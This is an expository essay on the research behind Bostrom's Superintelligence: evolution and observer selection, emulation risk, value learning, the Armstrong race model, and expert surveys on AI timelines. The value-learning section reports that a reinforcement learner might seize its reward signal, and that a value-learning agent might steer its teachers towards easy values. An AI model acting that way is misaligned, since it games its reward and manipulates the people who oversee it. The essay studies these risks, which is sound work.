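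It also assumes that evolution on Earth wasn't extraordinarily lucky. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who wondered how easily it evolves would live on one of those planets and find that evolution had produced their ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them. Human existence is therefore much weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily than it seems, and repeating one planet's worth of evolution might produce nothing intelligent.

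How far the effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question in probability. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. There would be many more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so on this assumption easy evolution looks likely almost before anyone examines the biology. Bostrom had argued against the assumption in earlier work. The main alternative is to reason as if you were a random sample from the observers who actually exist, and then the biology matters much more. Abilities that evolved separately in other lineages, such as the problem-solving of crows and octopuses, are useful evidence because human existence didn't require them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that on such alternatives intelligence could still be exceptionally hard to evolve. But the evidence rules out many ways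 it might be hard, so human evolution should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* was only partly Oxford work. The LessWrong post announcing it describes Shulman as a research fellow at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) and recommends the paper to readers who want to know what the institute has been producing.

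### Copying brains

Shulman and Bostrom took their figures for simulating neurons from the Future of Humanity Institute's brain emulation roadmap, which Sandberg and Bostrom had written in 2008, three years before the programme began. Bostrom describes it on his website as a 130-page report on the technology needed for emulation. Engineers would have to scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scans into a working model of its neurons and connections, and run the model on a powerful computer. Chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* has a diagram of these steps and a table of the capabilities they require.

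Emulation returns in chapter 14, where Bostrom asks whether it would be safer to develop emulations before other forms of AI. An emulation might inherit human motives, but humanity would probably face a second transition later, when more advanced AI arrived. If the chances of disaster at the two transitions are p₁ and p₂, the total risk is

p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂.

If emulation carries a 10 per cent risk and the AI that follows carries a 20 per cent risk, the total risk is 28 per cent. Developing emulation first would make sense only if going straight to AI carried a risk higher than 28 per cent.

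### Learning what to value

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it rewards. Dewey points out that such an agent's goal is to maximize its reward, which is not its makers' goal. A sufficiently capable agent might take control of the reward signal instead of doing the work. Dewey proposes "value learners", which start out uncertain about what they should value and treat their experience as evidence about it.

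Bostrom's version in Box 10 tells the AI to choose the action y that maximizes

Σ_w P(w | E, y) × Σ_U U(w) × P(V(U) | w).

Here w is a possible world, a complete way things could turn out, and E is all the evidence the AI has. P(w | E, y) is the probability of that world given the evidence and the action y. U is a candidate utility function, which gives each world w a score, U(w). V is the makers' criterion for the right values, V(U) means that U meets it, and P(V(U) | w) is the probability that this is true in world w. The Σs sum first over the candidate utility functions and then over the possible worlds. Dewey's original formula has the same structure but scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations instead of possible worlds.

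Suppose an AI is 80 per cent sure that a family wants their old house demolished. Demolition scores 10 if they want it and −100 if they don't, and leaving the house alone scores 0. The expected score for demolition is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the AI leaves the house standing. If it could easily ask the family, it would have good reason to, whereas an AI with a fixed goal of demolishing houses would have no reason to ask.

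The makers still have to do the hardest part, which is to supply V and say what counts as evidence about it. Dewey states this condition in the abstract. An agent that learns its values over time may also have reason to influence what it learns, for instance by steering its teachers towards values that are easy to satisfy. In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong worked out when this problem arises and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Armstrong's earlier institute report, *Utility Indifference* (2010), is in the book's bibliography.

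Dewey wrote the paper before joining the institute, so value learning came from outside the institute, but Dewey was working there while Bostrom wrote much of the book.

### The race model

Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, argued that an accidental AI disaster would threaten everyone, whereas most of the benefit of being first would go to the winner, so rivals might each accept more risk than is good for the world. Armstrong and colleagues later turned this argument into a game-theoretic model.

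In the game, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill at building AI, c, is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe AI is as bad for it as a disaster.

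Armstrong and colleagues consider three information conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. They compare the conditions in Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs.

When nobody knows anything, all the teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which costs it ε/n on average. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

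s = μ/(ne),

up to a maximum of 1. With μ = e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and run a 50 per cent risk of disaster. Five teams choose one fifth and run an 80 per cent risk.

The formulas for all three conditions give these risks:

| Teams and settings | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
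| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 3, e = 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The example of two teams with μ = 3 and e = 1 shows why knowing more can increase the risk of disaster. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by only a third of a point and the risk of disaster by half a point, so both stay completely safe. If they know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by only 0.2, the runner-up can overtake by cutting its safety a little more than the leader does. The leader has to lower its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk, which happens at s = 0.2. The risk of disaster is then 80 per cent, whereas a leader ahead by 1 or more can stay completely safe. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 30 per cent.

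A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, but it can then win only if its rival is even weaker. When capability matters a lot (high μ), this makes a dangerous winner less likely, and adding teams can reduce the risk because one of them is likely to be strong. Extra teams never make the race safer in the other two information conditions. Lower enmity always helps, and halving it removes the risk for two ignorant teams with μ = 1.

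Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the condition of complete ignorance, because research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. If they were right, the race could become more dangerous as the groups found out. The result depends on strong assumptions, including that all teams feel the same enmity and that each increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount. The model also leaves out what teams might learn from one another about safety. The result is therefore better evidence that information can be harmful than that it usually is.

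Bostrom adds in an endnote that revealing information whose content nobody yet knows always makes the model's race more dangerous on average, but that a particular discovery can help, for instance if the leader turns out to be unexpectedly far ahead. The model also affects his advice in the last chapter, where he recommends more research on AI strategy but warns in a note, citing Box 13, that some strategic information could be harmful.

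### What the bibliography leaves out

Bostrom thanks Shulman and Armstrong in his endnote on the race model but doesn't mention their joint report. *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading guide to the book, directs readers to the report for a fuller treatment. Timing may explain the omission, because the report is dated October 2013 and Bostrom was finishing the references at about the same time. The book's bibliography includes web pages he consulted on 26 October. The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), cites the book.

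The book doesn't cite "Thinking Inside the Box", and timing can't explain the omission, since the paper came out in 2012, in the same journal as *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom co-wrote the paper, which is about oracles, or question-answering systems, and chapter 10 of the book has a section on them. A missing reference is therefore weak evidence that a paper had no influence on the book.

The book's bibliography lists two of the twelve other publications on the Oxford Martin School's page for the programme: Drexler's *Radical Abundance* and "The Unilateralist's Curse". Some of the others probably came out too late to be included, and several are about patents or cities. But Bostrom also left out his own "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" and cited his 2002 paper on existential risks instead. The bibliography includes an earlier paper on AI predictions by Armstrong and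 Kaj Sotala, but not the later one on the School's list.

Frey and Osborne's study is the most noticeable absence, since chapter 11 has a section on wages and unemployment. But Frey and Osborne wanted to know which existing jobs machines might take over first. Bostrom was writing about an economy in which machines could do nearly all human work more cheaply, so a ranking of occupations would have been of little use to him there.

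## What did the expert surveys find, and how did the book use them?

The first chapter of *Superintelligence* ends with a survey of AI experts that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. In the invitation letter, they told the experts that the results would appear in Bostrom's book and on the programme's website.

### The questions and the answers

Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the phrase "human-level" because it tended to provoke resistance. The book keeps the abbreviation and the definition but spells it out as "human-level machine intelligence", which suggests a closer likeness to the human mind than the question required. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs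 that most people do. A machine that could do only the most common jobs would satisfy only the second meaning.

The first question was about which research approaches would contribute most, partly to make respondents think about what HLMI would involve before they put a date on it. For the second, they gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability of existing, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". The dates therefore take no account of wars or other disasters that might delay research.

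For the third question, respondents estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI and within thirty. For the fourth, they divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with the worst labelled "existential catastrophe".

| Group | Replies | HLMI: 10%, 50%, 90% (medians) | Superintelligence within 2 and 30 years of HLMI (medians) | Extremely bad outcome (mean) |
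|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference 2011, polled November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 2023, 2048, 2080 | 10%, 60% | 18% |
| Oxford conferences, polled December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022, 2040, 2065 | 15%, 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association, polled April 2013 | 26 of 250 | 2020, 2050, 2093 | 5%, 55% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors, polled May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 2024, 2050, 2070 | 5%, 50% | 8% |
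| Combined | 170 of 549 | 2022, 2040, 2075 | 10%, 75% | 18% |

The medians in the book match those in the published paper, but accounts differ on the figures for an extremely bad outcome. Some give 7.6 per cent for the most cited authors and 17.2 per cent for the combined sample, while the paper gives 8 and 18. Rounding explains only the first difference. Weighting each group's mean by its number of replies gives 17.0 per cent for the combined sample, so the paper's 18 is probably slightly too high.

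The 2075 date may also leave out some respondents. Twenty-eight of the 170 ticked "never" for a 90 per cent probability of HLMI, and Müller and Bostrom excluded these answers from their averages. If the medians also exclude them, 2075 is the median for the other 142, and only about 42 per cent of all respondents were 90 per cent confident of HLMI by then.

### Who replied

The two conference groups made up 36 per cent of the people invited but sent 115 of the 170 replies, or 68 per cent. These participants knew who was asking, since Müller had organised the 2011 conference and the institute had hosted the Oxford ones. People who go to a conference on general AI presumably tend to think it achievable. The Oxford participants received the questionnaire about ten days after a meeting at which Bostrom had lectured on the control problem, and they gave the highest probability of catastrophe. They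 sent 42 per cent of all replies, and the combined 50 per cent date, 2040, is the same as theirs, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050.

People who think the subject misguided may also have been less likely to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom tested for this bias by sending personal emails to 28 non-respondents, urging them to answer. Three did, and their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later. But those three are a poor guide to the views of the other 25, who didn't answer even after a personal request.

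The most cited authors are the best check on the conference groups, because Müller and Bostrom chose them by citations and not by interest in the subject. The most cited group's 50 per cent date is ten years later than the date for all groups combined, and its 90 per cent date is five years earlier. So the finding that experts thought HLMI about as likely as not by mid-century doesn't depend on the respondents from the Oxford conferences.

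The most cited authors were much less worried than the Oxford group about what happens after HLMI. They put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI at 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent in the Oxford group, and the chance of catastrophe at 8 per cent, compared with 24 per cent. None of them picked whole brain emulation as a promising approach, whereas 46 per cent of the Oxford group did. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* later summarised the split over catastrophe as around 20 per cent among people in philosophical or speculative fields and around 7 per cent among ordinary technical researchers. This disagreement concerns the book's main subject, but it does not show in the combined figures.

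Even for the dates, 29 replies aren't enough to establish what all 100 experts thought. About fifteen of the 29 gave 2050 or earlier as their 50 per cent date. For 2050 to be the median of the whole group, about 35 of the 71 who didn't reply would also have had to choose 2050 or earlier.

An older poll produced very different results. Müller and Bostrom obtained its unpublished data from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held fifty years after the workshop there that launched the field. Of 123 participants, 50 said that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said they never would. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is a harder test than doing most jobs, which may explain part of the difference. But the audience included many prominent AI researchers, and the poll's results fit poorly with Bostrom's remark in the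 book that his figures agree with those of other surveys.

### What the book does with the numbers

Bostrom warns that the samples are small and may not represent experts in general. He also cites Nils Nilsson, a longtime AI researcher and historian of the field, who gave the years 2030, 2050 and 2100 for the same three probabilities. He then disagrees with the survey on three points.

Bostrom thinks the experts put too little probability on late dates. A 10 per cent chance that HLMI will still not exist in 2075, or even 2100, seems too low to him, partly because AI researchers have usually underestimated how hard it is to make systems work reliably in the real world. Compared with the experts, he also expects superintelligence to follow HLMI sooner, and he thinks the outcome is more likely to be extremely good or extremely bad and less likely to be in between. He says his reasons will become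 clear later in the book, so he does not base these views on the survey.

Bostrom draws only what he calls a "weak conclusion" from the numbers, which is that HLMI has a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, that superintelligence might follow fairly soon, and that the results could include human extinction. At the very least, he says, the topic is "worth a closer look". The sampling problems do little to weaken a conclusion this modest. Even if the most cited authors' estimate of 8 per cent were double the true figure, a 4 per cent chance of existential catastrophe would still justify some research.

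Müller and Bostrom draw a bolder conclusion in their own paper, that "the experts think that superintelligence is likely to come in a few decades". That is a strong claim to base on 170 replies. But they also offer an argument that doesn't depend on the survey: they know of no compelling reason to expect AI progress to halt, or to expect superintelligent systems to be good for humanity.

### The 2011 conference poll

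The institute had already polled the guests at its Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom used a stricter definition of human-level machine intelligence, which required it to be able to replace people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The 35 respondents' median dates for the three probabilities were 2028, 2050 and 2150, though two respondents thought human-level machine intelligence was impossible.

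The respondents gave more weight to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes than to moderate ones. Many individuals gave strong weight to both extremes, so the pattern was not simply a split between optimists and pessimists. Bostrom's view in the book is therefore closer to the view of the 2011 guests than to that of the most cited authors, who gave a 40 per cent probability to an outcome that was good on balance and 28 per cent to the two extremes combined.

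One question in the poll asked whether IBM's computer Watson would beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the next month. The guests gave it a median chance of 64.5 per cent, and Watson won. Philosophers were a little more sceptical than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sandberg and Bostrom described the whole exercise as an informal poll of a self-selected group, with "limited reliability and validity".

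### Why experts might be bad at this

The book says predictions about AI "are as confident as they are diverse", a phrase from the opening of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI*. They used 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) had collected, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of these to a single year, using the midpoint for ranges.

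Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts. People become good judges when they repeat similar tasks and quickly find out whether they were right, but no forecaster had had that feedback on human-level AI, because nobody had ever seen one arrive. They also distinguished progress by "grind", which takes a lot of predictable work, from progress that needs a new insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take. As an example of insight, they gave the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers unsolved since the nineteenth century, and asked how anyone could predict the date of a proof.

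The data looked as bad as the theory suggested. Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions labelled expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Few predictions fit the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 testable predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Müller and Bostrom knew of the tendency to place AI about 25 years away, and the combined median in their own survey was 2040, about 27 years after they finished polling.

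One of the main findings was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the paper had not really compared experts with non-experts. The spreadsheet column that supposedly identified experts recorded the method used to reach each prediction, and "expert authority" was one of those methods. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

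Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession. Of the predictions by general AI researchers, 54 per cent put the arrival of general AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. The data were sparse, but they support the suspicion that a conference on general AI is a poor place to find typical expert opinion. The correction came two years after the book, but the phrase Bostrom quotes from the paper is still accurate because the predictions were diverse.

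### Later surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest survey of AI researchers so far, with 2,778 respondents who had recently published at leading venues. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. The 50 per cent date had been 2060 in their 2022 survey and 2061 in 2016. The paper also uses the abbreviation HLMI, but for a much harder goal than doing most jobs as well as a typical person. By 2023, researchers expected machines to reach this harder goal at about the time the most cited authors had once given for the easier one.

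The wording of the question greatly affected the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50 per cent date moved to 2116, although the two dates should be nearly the same. Their respondents also put HLMI 17 years away when given a probability and asked for a year, but 34 years away when given a year and asked for a probability. Müller and Bostrom used only the first method, so the second might well have given them later dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations and suggests reporting a range, from a 20 per cent chance by 2048 to an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

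Expert opinion about what would follow HLMI has changed less than predictions of when it will arrive. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10 per cent chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of HLMI and 60 per cent within thirty, fairly close to the most cited authors' 5 and 50 per cent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median probability of extinction or something similarly bad was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. The most cited authors' mean of 8 per cent is similar, although means and medians aren't strictly comparable.

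A more recent panel gave later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026 about AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. Counting the other 20 per cent as later or never would move the 50 per cent date into the 2050s.

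### The forecasts against events

By late 2026 no AI system could do most human professions, many of which involve physical work. The 10 per cent dates of 2022 and 2024 had passed, but this does not count against the experts, since a 10 per cent forecast should usually fail to come true. The 50 per cent dates are still years away. The respondents had less foresight about methods. They chose cognitive science most often as a promising approach (48 per cent), ahead of neural networks (40 per cent), faster hardware (37 per cent) and large datasets (36 per cent). Today's leading systems depend chiefly on the last three.

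Forecasters have often expected particular achievements later than they happened. In chapter 1, Bostrom suggested that programs might beat the world champion at Go in about a decade at the current rate of improvement. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, including Armstrong and Sotala's example, the Riemann hypothesis. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. If the experts had spread their 60 per cent evenly over the fifteen years, they would have given each year only a 4 per cent chance.

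Software shows the same tendency. The research group METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the length of task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though perhaps less than 80 per cent of the time.

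Forecasters who expect HLMI much earlier have done well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group, roughly "junior AI professionals", half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly accurate. But they had volunteered for a forecasting exercise, and predicting next year's test scores is much easier than predicting when machines will be able to do most people's jobs.
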